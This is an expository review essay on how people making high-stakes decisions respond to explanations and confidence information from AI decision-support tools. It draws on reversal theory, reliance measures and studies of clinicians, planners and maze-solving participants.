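# How people making high-stakes decisions respond to extra AI information and explanations

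## What counts as high stakes, extra information and hindrance

AI decision support is software that advises a person who still makes the final decision. Its recommendation, meaning the advice without any reasons, may be a diagnosis, a drug dose, or a yes or no on a loan. Designers often add a confidence score or an explanation. An explanation is anything meant to show why the AI gave its recommendation, such as a line of text, highlighted words, a heat map over an image or a few similar past cases. The usual hope is that reasons help people tell good advice from bad, but people with a serious task to finish may also find them a nuisance.

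Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, staged a high-stakes decision in a hospital simulation suite. An intensive care doctor examines a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looks over the chart and the monitor. A nurse asks what doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, the patient should have for the next hour. Far too much or far too little of either can kill the patient. After the doctor answers, a large screen shows the doses an AI recommends, with four different explanations, and the doctor has to confirm the prescription or change it. The explanations may help the doctor get the doses right, or they may only add more to read while the nurse waits.

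### Stakes, time pressure and frame of mind

The doctor's decision is dangerous, the nurse is waiting, and the doctor is presumably focused on the patient. Any one of these facts can change without the others changing.

A decision has high stakes when a wrong choice has serious consequences, either for the person deciding (lost money, blame) or for someone else (a patient, a borrower). Time pressure depends only on how long the person has, so a loan officer may have a week for a decision that could ruin a family, while a quiz contestant has five seconds for a question worth nothing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied time pressure but not stakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.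 Under the limit, the experts relied more on the AI's estimates, though they did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones any more often. The increased reliance is therefore an effect of time pressure and is not evidence about stakes.

Frame of mind is harder to define, and the most useful vocabulary for it comes from reversal theory, a theory of motivation. K. C. P. Smith and Michael Apter developed it in the early 1970s to explain sudden switches of mood and motive in child and family clinics, according to *Theory Overview*, a page on the reversal theory website. In *Experiencing Motivation*, Apter describes two states in which a person can do the same activity. In the telic state, the person focuses on the goal and treats the activity as just a way to reach it. In the paratelic state, the person focuses on the activity, and the goal, if there is one, is little more than an excuse.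 In Apter's example of cooking a meal for a friend, a telic cook wants to please the friend and would drop the cooking for any better way of doing that. A paratelic cook enjoys cooking and would carry on if the friend cancelled. People in the telic state tend to plan ahead and dislike arousal, so rising tension feels like anxiety, while in the paratelic state the same tension feels like excitement. On Apter's account, a person is always in one state or the other and can switch partway through a task. "Goal-focused" below means telic.

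The cook also shows that someone can be goal-focused when little is at stake. Nobody comes to harm if the meal is bad, but the cook is telic because of the place the goal has in the cook's mind, whatever the size of the possible loss. A person can also leave the telic state while the stakes stay the same. Apter describes a conference speaker who spends the hours before a talk in an anxious telic state and then, perhaps in the middle of the talk, starts to enjoy it, despite having as much to lose as before.

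Desselles and Apter (2013), in *Manipulating Motivational States*, list the ways researchers have tried to put people into the telic state: pay for good performance, the threat of an electric shock, and marks that count towards a course grade. All of these raise the stakes, and they are a reasonable approach. But Desselles and Apter insist that researchers then ask participants what they experienced, because people's own thoughts, or being in one state for long enough, can switch them back. An experimenter who doubles a bonus has therefore raised the stakes, but can only guess whether participants are in the telic state until someone asks them.

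Guessing people's state of mind from the subject matter is no safer. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search*, sorted search sessions by topic into telic (health, jobs, finance) and paratelic (entertainment, art, beauty). Correcting for the difference raised their best model's accuracy at detecting struggling searchers on phones from 88 to 92 per cent, so topic probably carries some information about state of mind. But one of their examples of a struggling searcher is a person who typed more than twenty queries about dye for curly hair, which best fits the beauty category but does not sound playful. Likewise, a task about loans or skin cancer may not put a paid volunteer in a serious mood.

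### When added information gets in the way

Perceived impediment is a person's judgement that added information gets in the way of finishing the task. The idea comes from research on advertising. In 2004 Cho and Cheon proposed a model in which people avoid internet advertisements partly because they see advertisements as getting in the way of what they went online to do, which the model calls perceived goal impediment. Seyedghorban, Tahernejad and Matanda (2016), in *Reinquiry into advertising avoidance on the internet*, replicated and extended the model, and looked at goal impediment alongside past bad experiences with advertisements and the feeling that a page is cluttered with them.

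Explanations on a doctor's screen could plausibly hinder the doctor in three ways. Reading an explanation takes time, which delays the prescription. Four explanations at once may well look like clutter. And a doctor whom the system has misled before may have stopped looking at them.

The analogy is limited because advertisements serve the advertiser. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that older research on advice often dealt with advisers who had their own interests, such as financial advisers seeking a bonus, whereas developers often build AI advisers to serve the person making the decision. A reader also loses almost nothing by skipping an advertisement, while a doctor who skips an explanation may miss the clue that the dose is wrong.

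People focused on a goal can still take in extra information, even from advertisements. The University of Kansas' *Study shows purpose for being online drives whether people will avoid ads* (2018) covers research by Bang, Kim and Choi on advertisements that match the content of a page and do not stand out from it. Bang concluded that these can work very well on people who are looking for information but may backfire with people who are browsing for fun. If that carries over, I would expect a goal-focused doctor to tolerate an explanation that bears on the dose and resent one that repeats the chart. Intensive care is very different from web browsing, so I would treat this as a hypothesis only.

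### Two opposed predictions

When the stakes rise, people may study explanations more, because missing an error does more harm. Apter's speaker does this before the talk, looking up references to be sure of the facts. People may instead study explanations less, because anything beyond the answer delays them in reaching their goal. In another of Apter's examples, someone who is walking to work and must be punctual is less easily diverted than someone out for a stroll.

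So reversal theory is consistent with either outcome and doesn't predict which will occur. That depends on whether the person sees the explanation as helping them reach their goal or as delaying them. For example, a doctor who suspects that the recommended dose is off has much more use for reasons than one who is already sure. Similarly, according to a cost-benefit account that researchers have tested with maze puzzles, people check the AI when the burden of checking is smaller than the harm from the mistakes it might prevent.

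Both predictions are about how much people read, and reading more doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. High stakes could lead a doctor to read all four explanations and be persuaded that a dangerous dose is right, or to read none of them and stick to a first answer that was correct.

### Answer, advice, answer again

Reliance means letting the AI's recommendation determine or change one's decision. How often people agree with the AI is a poor measure of reliance, because a doctor who prescribes what the AI recommends might have prescribed it anyway. Researchers get around this by having people answer once on their own and again after seeing the AI's advice.

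In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) used the procedure with human advisers. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with their own first estimate and one from another student, and gave a final estimate, with a small bonus for accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues used the procedure with an AI and a question with only two answers. Their 200 participants read hotel reviews, judged each one genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and judged again. Half of them also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the verdict.

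Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The disagreements that remain give two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
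- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist disagrees with an AI about whether each of twenty scans shows a tumour. The AI is right on ten scans, and the radiologist switches to its answer on six of them, so RAIR is 6/10, or 0.6. The other four are cases of underreliance, which means rejecting a correct recommendation. The radiologist was initially right on the remaining ten scans and keeps that answer on four, so RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. The other six are cases of overreliance, which means following a wrong recommendation. The radiologist had ten correct answers before the advice and has ten after it, so comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the AI made no difference, even though its advice changed six wrong answers to right and six right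 answers to wrong.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because a person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never does has the reverse. In the hotel experiment, RAIR was 0.30 without explanations and 0.39 with them, while RSR went from 0.72 to 0.69. The rise in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small drop in RSR could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the highlights made people more willing to accept good advice and not much more likely to accept bad advice. But the stakes were low, with 12 cents for a correct answer, and the AI was unusually inaccurate, because Schemmer and colleagues had picked the reviews so that it was right only half the time.

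RAIR and RSR need a right answer to score against. For doses in sepsis there often isn't one: Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describe a field with wide variation between doctors and no clear optimum. What researchers can still measure is how far the advice moved the dose:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

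If a doctor starts at 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the weight is (150 − 100)/(300 − 100) = 0.25, meaning the doctor moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the doctor adopted it in full.

The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, an explanation that supplies those reasons should increase the weight people give the advice. The rise in RAIR in the hotel experiment gives some support to this.

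The formula gives undefined or misleading results in some ordinary situations. When the AI recommends exactly the dose the doctor had in mind, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the AI recommends 105 and the doctor goes from 100 to 110, the weight is 2, which suggests a huge influence even though the dose changed only slightly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also cautions about advice close to the first estimate. A doctor who reacts to a recommendation of 200 by cutting the dose from 100 to 50 gets a weight of −0.5. Researchers often force such values into the range from 0 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can hide how strongly people reacted. They also discuss a variant that divides the size of the change by that change plus the remaining distance to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it gives the doctor who cut the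 dose to 50 a score of 50/(50 + 150) = 0.25, the same as a doctor who went a quarter of the way towards the AI's recommendation.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also make them more independent than they would be if the advice arrived with the question. This is a form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they accept AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used this two-step procedure, and 20 had novices as participants. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from novices who had already answered before they saw the advice.

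### Ratings, attention and decisions

None of these numbers measures whether the doctor felt helped or hindered. Researchers have to ask doctors that, and the answers are a poor guide to what doctors do. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients on a computer and afterwards rated how useful the AI's explanations had been. The ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors' prescriptions followed the AI when it explained itself. In the simulation suite, where 19 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of an explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it. The number of looks was also unrelated to how far the AI moved the dose. With only 19 doctors, the simulation could have missed a modest link, so the larger experiment is stronger evidence.

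Such mismatches can have innocent explanations. A doctor can understand a familiar chart at a glance and rate it highly, or stare at a confusing one and rate it useless. Effort in general is hard to interpret. One searcher in the logs of Luo and colleagues went through more than 900 results for ideas on how to propose marriage and enjoyed the whole session, but a count of clicks would have suggested a struggle. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

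A doctor may never look at an explanation because they don't need it, rather than because they find it a hindrance. Another may read all of it, change the dose because of it, and later complain that it slowed them down.

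## Whether people say AI explanations get in their way

No published study appears to have asked people directly whether AI explanations get in their way. A direct test would put people into a telic state, or at least ask them whether they were in one. It would give them an AI's explanation while they worked on a decision that mattered to them, then ask whether the explanation had got in the way. Luo and colleagues applied reversal theory to people searching on computers, but those people had no AI adviser. The advertising researchers asked only about hindrance from advertisements.

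The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer, how hard an explanation is to sift through, whether a decision still feels like their own, and what they would want from an AI tool at work. The answers don't establish whether explanations get in people's way, since people can find an explanation hard to work through and still be glad to have it.

### Six imagined decisions

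In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) surveyed 698 adults in the United States in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI had made a decision or prediction about someone. Two scenarios were medical results, one bad (a high risk of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and one good. Two were film recommendations, one welcome and one unwelcome. The other two were a bank refusing a loan and a driving app predicting an arrival 20 minutes later than usual.

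Before seeing any explanations, participants rated their scenario on five-point scales. They rated the loan refusal, the bad diagnosis and the late arrival as higher-stakes and more urgent than the film recommendations. They also rated how necessary they felt it was to think deliberately and investigate the reasons for the decision, which Ahn and Alikhani call motivation. This was higher for the loan refusal and the bad diagnosis than for the films. People in the driving scenario were more likely to feel that they didn't have enough time to investigate, and people in the medical scenario felt less able to make sense of the information by themselves.

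So people say they want reasons more when more is at stake, which fits the prediction that high stakes make people study explanations more closely. But the comparison doesn't isolate stakes, because the loan refusal and the bad diagnosis were also more urgent than the films, and both were bad news, which is itself a reason to ask why. The driving scenario is perhaps the most relevant to whether explanations get in the way, because someone who wants reasons but has no time to read them is likely to find a long explanation a nuisance.

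Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision. For the refused loan, they differed roughly as follows:

| Explanation | What the applicant reads about | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every factor behind the refusal | Full |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan | Minimal |
| Contrast with another person | An applicant who got a loan, and how they differ | Minimal |
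| Contrast with the past | The applicant's own earlier situation, when the outcome was the opposite | Minimal |
| Similar case, short | A few features of another applicant whom the bank refused | Minimal |
| Similar case, full | All the relevant features of another applicant whom the bank refused | Full |

Participants ranked the explanations by how difficult it was to tell important from unimportant information in each, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring hindrance. Ahn and Alikhani use this ranking to measure extraneous load, the mental effort that comes from the way information is presented and not from the difficulty of the subject. They reversed all the rankings so that a high score is always good, so a low score here means high extraneous load.

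People in Ahn and Alikhani's study found the two fully detailed explanations harder to sift through than the short ones. But they ranked the complete explanation highest for improving their understanding of the decision, and also for sufficiency, usefulness, trust and overall preference. This suggests that they didn't judge explanations mainly by the effort of sifting through them. In the study's statistical model, the best predictor of how people valued an explanation was how much they felt it had helped them understand.

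People in the loan refusal scenario liked the complete explanation less than people in the other scenarios did, and they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant best. A refused applicant presumably wants to know what to change, and a list of everything the bank considered may make that hard to find. For the late arrival, a short comparison with the usual journey (heavy snow last night, no snow normally) did about as well as the complete explanation. High stakes don't seem to make people want as much information as possible, at least when a shorter explanation tells them what they need to know.

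When participants explained their rankings in writing, they used the word "easy" 126 times and "detailed" only 34 times, even though the most detailed explanation ranked highest. Some complaints were about content or tone rather than effort. Fifteen people were unhappy with the explanations, particularly with the use of demographic data, and six asked that explanations not sound cold or sarcastic. A shorter explanation would not satisfy someone who objects to the bank mentioning their age.

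The survey has two serious limits as evidence on whether explanations get in people's way. First, participants could not choose to have no explanation, an option that other researchers have offered people in loan decisions. The highest-ranked of the six explanations might therefore still be worse than none, and Ahn and Alikhani suggest that later studies include that comparison. Second, participants were reading about decisions that an AI had already made, in a survey that took a median of 11.6 minutes. They had no decision of their own to finish, so there was very little for an explanation to interfere with.

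### A small loss of ownership

An explanation could also get in the way by making people feel that the AI has already made the decision. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *The Transparency Paradox*, a study of 557 undergraduates, mainly business students, who took part for course credit. The students read ten workplace cases, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI's recommendation. Half saw six to eight bullet points of reasons with each recommendation, and the other half saw only a brief statement. After each case, the students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision" and "I would have control over the final outcome".

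Felt autonomy averaged 3.73 among students who saw the detailed reasons and 3.84 among those who saw only the brief statement. The difference of 0.11 points is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.19). If one student were picked at random from each group, the student who saw only the brief statement would report more autonomy about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the reasons had no effect.

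Margondai and colleagues call the effect robust, which seems too strong. The difference is statistically significant in two of the six individual cases they report, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.030. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The evidence for the overall difference is stronger, since the published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of roughly 0.02. The effect is probably real, but few people would notice it.

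The results by type of student are less certain. Students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more autonomous with detailed reasons (3.95 against 3.89), while the others felt less so (3.64 against 3.80). Autonomy ratings fell by about 0.2 points among extraverts and hardly at all among introverts. People could quite plausibly differ in this way, but Margondai and colleagues examined many traits, and some of the patterns don't fit their explanation. They suggest that experience protects older students, because the effect disappears at ages 23 to 25, but it reappears at 0.14 points among students aged 26 and over. There were only 35 of these students, so both the disappearance and the return could easily be noise.

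The complexity of the decision made almost no difference. The detailed reasons lowered the students' autonomy scores by about 0.1 points in routine cases and slightly less in complex ones.

People can also feel less ownership of a decision without feeling hindered. A student might welcome eight good reasons for hiring a candidate and, because of those reasons, feel that the choice was less their own. When Margondai and colleagues asked at the end how the students felt about working with AI, the two groups gave similar answers about their capability, confidence, autonomy and responsibility. The students had nothing at stake in the cases, and they were rating how they thought they would feel.

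### When clinicians want reasons

Clinicians have real tasks that an explanation could interrupt. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning.

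Six of the 14 clinicians linked the need for an explanation to the complexity of the patient's condition or of the decision. One nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that might be mistaken for another lung disease. Rahman and colleagues write that explanations are often unnecessary for allocating beds, ordering routine blood tests and giving pain relief. Two of the clinicians said junior staff need explanations more because they are still learning. Senior staff would look at an explanation mainly when the AI's output surprised them.

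The clinicians disagreed more about what makes an explanation worth reading than about whether explanations are good. Seven thought that AI explanations could relieve overload at busy times by sorting the information and pointing in a clear direction. But one doctor described a display that took a long time to read as "wasteful or distracting you from a patient", and a senior doctor said that information out of context could alone make them less certain. Seven asked for explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

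A handful of opinions offer some support for the guess, carried over from the advertising research, that a goal-focused doctor would resent an explanation that only repeats the chart. The prototype could give a patient's length of stay as a reason for its warning. A senior nurse said this added little because everyone already knows that long stays raise the risk of complications, but that the physiological measurements definitely did add something. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, instead of routine figures like length of stay.

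The interviews can't show how these clinicians would behave with a working system. Eleven had used decision support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tools. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting used to a tool and less once they trust it. That is a reasonable prediction, but they interviewed each clinician only once and did not follow anyone's use of a tool over time. The counts include only clinicians who raised a point, so the eight who didn't mention complexity may well have agreed with those who did.

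The clinicians' tolerance of poor explanations was also tested only with correct warnings, because Rahman and colleagues chose cases without false alarms. For each patient, they showed explanations from two methods that differed on the causes of the warning or their order of importance. The clinicians were mostly untroubled, and six said or implied that an accurate warning mattered more than an accurate explanation. They might have seen a misleading explanation as much more harmful if the warning had been false.

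*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a synthesis of interview research, reports that clinicians particularly want explanations when the AI's result differs from their own judgement. They were frustrated when the AI contradicted them and they couldn't find out why. RAIR and RSR are calculated from disagreements like these, so clinicians seem to want explanations most in the cases used to judge whether they rely on AI appropriately. Not everyone agreed that explanations were essential. Some clinicians remarked that doctors are black boxes too, and that nobody asks them to account for every diagnosis.

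### Added work and added time

If explanations are a burden, clinicians should report more work or take longer. Several studies in ophthalmology have tested this. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (*Human Factors*, April 2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy, perceptions and workflow.

Explanations sometimes save time. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021), ophthalmologists read microscope images of the cornea for signs of a fungal infection. Novices took longer per image with an AI's help than without it. When the AI also supplied maps explaining its result, they were faster than with the AI alone. They were still slower than when working unaided, but not by a statistically significant amount. A plausible reason is that novices given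 only the AI's result search the whole image for what it detected, while a map shows them where to look. More experienced readers showed the same pattern, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Whether explanations slow doctors down therefore depends on the comparison. Doctors may well take longer with an AI that explains its answers than with no AI at all, but they may take no longer than with an AI that gives only its answer, and may even be faster.

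Self-reported workload gives little sign of a burden either. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), 87 optometrists judged whether 20 patient cases should be referred for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. AI support did not increase the workload they reported. In 2025 Hunsicker and Sonntag asked 11 ophthalmologists to try a decision support system for two diseases of the retina, and it scored 81.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. That is a good score, but it rates the whole system rather than the explanations alone.

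People complain more about explanations when their time is limited. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes usability research in which clinicians using a breast cancer system under realistic time limits often had difficulty interpreting the explanations. Responses also depend on the explanation's format. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians made simulated diagnoses with an AI that presented its reasons in different formats. Decision trees were associated with lower mental load, but the physicians trusted and preferred highlighted text, which was closer to how they normally read and reason. The experiment detected no effect of format on accuracy. As in Ahn and Alikhani's survey, people did not most like the explanation that took the least effort, so designers who try to minimize effort may remove something users value.

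### Whether these opinions predict reliance

The business students' small loss of ownership would matter more if people who feel less responsible for a decision also follow more bad advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar link in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 online participants to judge, with an AI's help, whether each of twelve cars was priced above or below $15,000. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI was right 98 per cent of the time in testing, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it produce clear mistakes.

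Matschak and colleagues count the switches that RAIR and RSR are based on. They call a switch to the AI's right answer a "positive consultation" and a switch to its wrong answer a "negative consultation". Because these are counts rather than shares, someone who starts with more right answers has more chances to switch to a wrong one.

Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and this had two opposite effects on negative consultations, in which people give up a right answer for a wrong one. The direct effect was fewer negative consultations. But people who found the AI more transparent also believed more strongly in its competence and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for positive consultations, so the explanations seem to have affected people's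 resistance to bad advice without a similar effect on their willingness to accept good advice.

On this evidence, perceptions do predict reliance, but they may not cause it. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, so the explanations did cause people to see the AI as more transparent. But they could not assign trust or a sense of responsibility, and they measured both in a survey after the twelve cars. Reliance could therefore have produced these beliefs, since someone who had just gone along with the AI several times might well conclude that it must be competent, or that any mistakes were its fault.

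The stakes were also low, and Matschak and colleagues describe their theory as being about repeated decisions that each carry little personal risk. They cite research in which people who expect to answer for a decision think more carefully and show less bias. An intensive care doctor who would have to defend a fatal dose may be less ready to pass responsibility to the AI than someone guessing the price of a car.

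*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the optometrist experiment, reports that optometrists were right in 51 per cent of cases alone and 60 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 80 per cent. Adding explanations did not improve on the recommendations alone. Explanations drew the optometrists' answers closer to the AI's, and those the system produced to account for a decision it had already reached increased overreliance. AI support had not added to the optometrists' reported workload, which suggests that explanations can do harm even when people don't find them a nuisance.

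*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions, eye movements and decisions in the same people. A bad rota can leave a ward short of nurses, but planners normally have weeks to get it right. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used a prototype that suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Each person accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

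The 16 participants in Rollwagen and colleagues' study generally viewed the explanations positively and looked at them. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the AI's advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed (5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without, on a seven-point scale). Questionnaires on user experience and trust showed no significant differences. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect, but the averages show no sign of one.

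The explanations didn't noticeably lengthen the task. The average times people spent looking at the advice, the list of rule violations and the shift plan add up to about 162 seconds in both versions. With explanations, though, people spent less of that time looking at the plan itself. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, which would mean they helped. It could also mean that people checked less than they should have. The number of accepted suggestions can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether people accepted the right ones.

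Confidence was the only rating related to acceptance. People who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions. They may have been confident in their own planning and seen less need for the AI's. If so, the number of suggestions people accept is a poor guide to their opinion of the explanations, just as the number of times the intensive care doctors looked at the explanations was a poor guide to theirs.

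Experienced staff can also gain confidence from explanations without relying more on the AI. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images. Seeing an AI's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations made them more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the AI or their reliance on it. Some did worse with the explanations than without them.

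The clearest drawback of extra information in the nurse scheduling study came from confidence information, not from explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed participants forecasts of how much care the ward's patients would need and how many staff would be absent. In one version, each forecast had a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. They were still very good at picking out the days when the plan needed changing. But most did badly when asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, even though they could click a button for an explanation of how to read the band. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but most of these participants couldn't tell which days' forecasts warranted it.

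## Maze puzzles and the cost of checking the AI

In a workshop paper on explainable AI (XAI), *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people ignore an explanation when checking the AI takes more effort than it is worth. A fuller version, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), tested this account in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help.

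### Overreliance as a choice

By 2022, many experiments had found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed one theory, that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form rules of thumb about whether and when to follow the AI. On that view, designers need cognitive forcing to make people think.

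Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that overreliance is a choice, though often an unconscious one. They borrowed the idea from behavioural economists, who had long described people as spending mental effort only when the likely reward justifies it. Someone who sees an AI's answer can accept it with almost no effort, solve the problem alone, or check what the AI did. On this view, an explanation should increase checking only if it makes checking much easier.

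Many earlier explanations hadn't made the AI's answers easier to check. In one experiment, people answered reading comprehension questions, and the AI's written argument took about as much effort to follow as the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal using the AI's list of ingredients, but adding up the calories of each ingredient was no easier than guessing the total.

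The account also implies that people should check more when an error would have worse consequences for them. Some people say they do, though the evidence here is all self-reported. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 per cent said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked according to the likely consequences of an error, while 38 per cent said they always checked.

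### Five studies with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which led out. The AI was simulated, so Vasconcelos and colleagues could decide when it made mistakes. They set its accuracy at 80 per cent, slightly below the 83.5 per cent that people in pilot tests achieved alone, so that always following the AI would offer no advantage. The basic explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

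Participants first practised, and were told whether their answers were right. In the main part they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accepted.

The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze: 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half of the participants saw the highlighted route and half saw only the AI's answer. The coefficients in an appendix to the 2022 paper imply roughly these rates of overreliance for a typical participant and maze, which may differ from the raw averages:

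| Maze | Answer only | Answer with highlighted route |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 67% | 27% |

The drop in overreliance is large and well supported for hard mazes, but could be chance for medium ones. The easy mazes, where explanations had no effect, are weak evidence for Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. They count this result as support because an explanation saves little effort when the maze is easy to solve anyway. But people almost never accepted a wrong answer on the easy mazes, so there was almost no overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

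The second study tested whether explanations have to be easy to use. Another 170 people saw the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were about five times those of people who had seen the highlights, on both medium and hard mazes. On hard mazes, that would raise overreliance from 27 per cent to about 65 per cent, roughly the rate with no explanation. Both formats gave the same information, so this is good evidence that the effort of using an explanation affects overreliance.

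In their third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors even easier to see. Sixteen people saw a line that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue after crossing one. Overreliance on hard mazes was 0 per cent with the blue line and perhaps 7 per cent with the line that stopped, though with so few people the second estimate is very rough. The result shows that people reject an answer when they can see that it's wrong. It is less useful as a model for design, because software that can mark the exact point where its reasoning fails could correct the answer itself.

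### Paying more for correct answers

The fourth study comes closest of the five to testing the effect of stakes. In it, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus as with the large one. For example, if people had accepted 50 per cent of wrong answers with the small bonus, they would have accepted about 28 per cent with the large one.

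In the same study, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 12 times as high without the highlighted route as with it. Making the AI easy to check therefore had a much larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50.

The bonus clearly made people more careful, but it may not have made them use the explanations more. Half of the participants got no explanation, and the published analysis combines them with those who did when estimating the bonus's effect. People who wanted the 50 cents could have studied the highlighted route or ignored the AI and solved the maze themselves, and either would have lowered overreliance. The estimate is also based on few AI errors, since each person probably saw only about two wrong answers at each bonus level.

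All of these results concern only wrong advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that the maze studies ignored other kinds of reliance. Participants saw the AI's answer along with the maze, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for them. A larger bonus could have made people more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. The highlights, at least, seem to have done more than raise suspicion, because in an exploratory analysis they also raised overall accuracy on the hard mazes.

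### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with both the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the second option started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. The difference between 100 credits and the final offer was the amount a participant would give up.

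According to the 2022 appendix, people gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted route but only 7 for written directions. They gave up about 27 for highlights on the harder mazes and 10 on the easier ones. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. The rule for updating offers, as printed, can also raise the offer just after someone has accepted a lower one, so the order of these amounts is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

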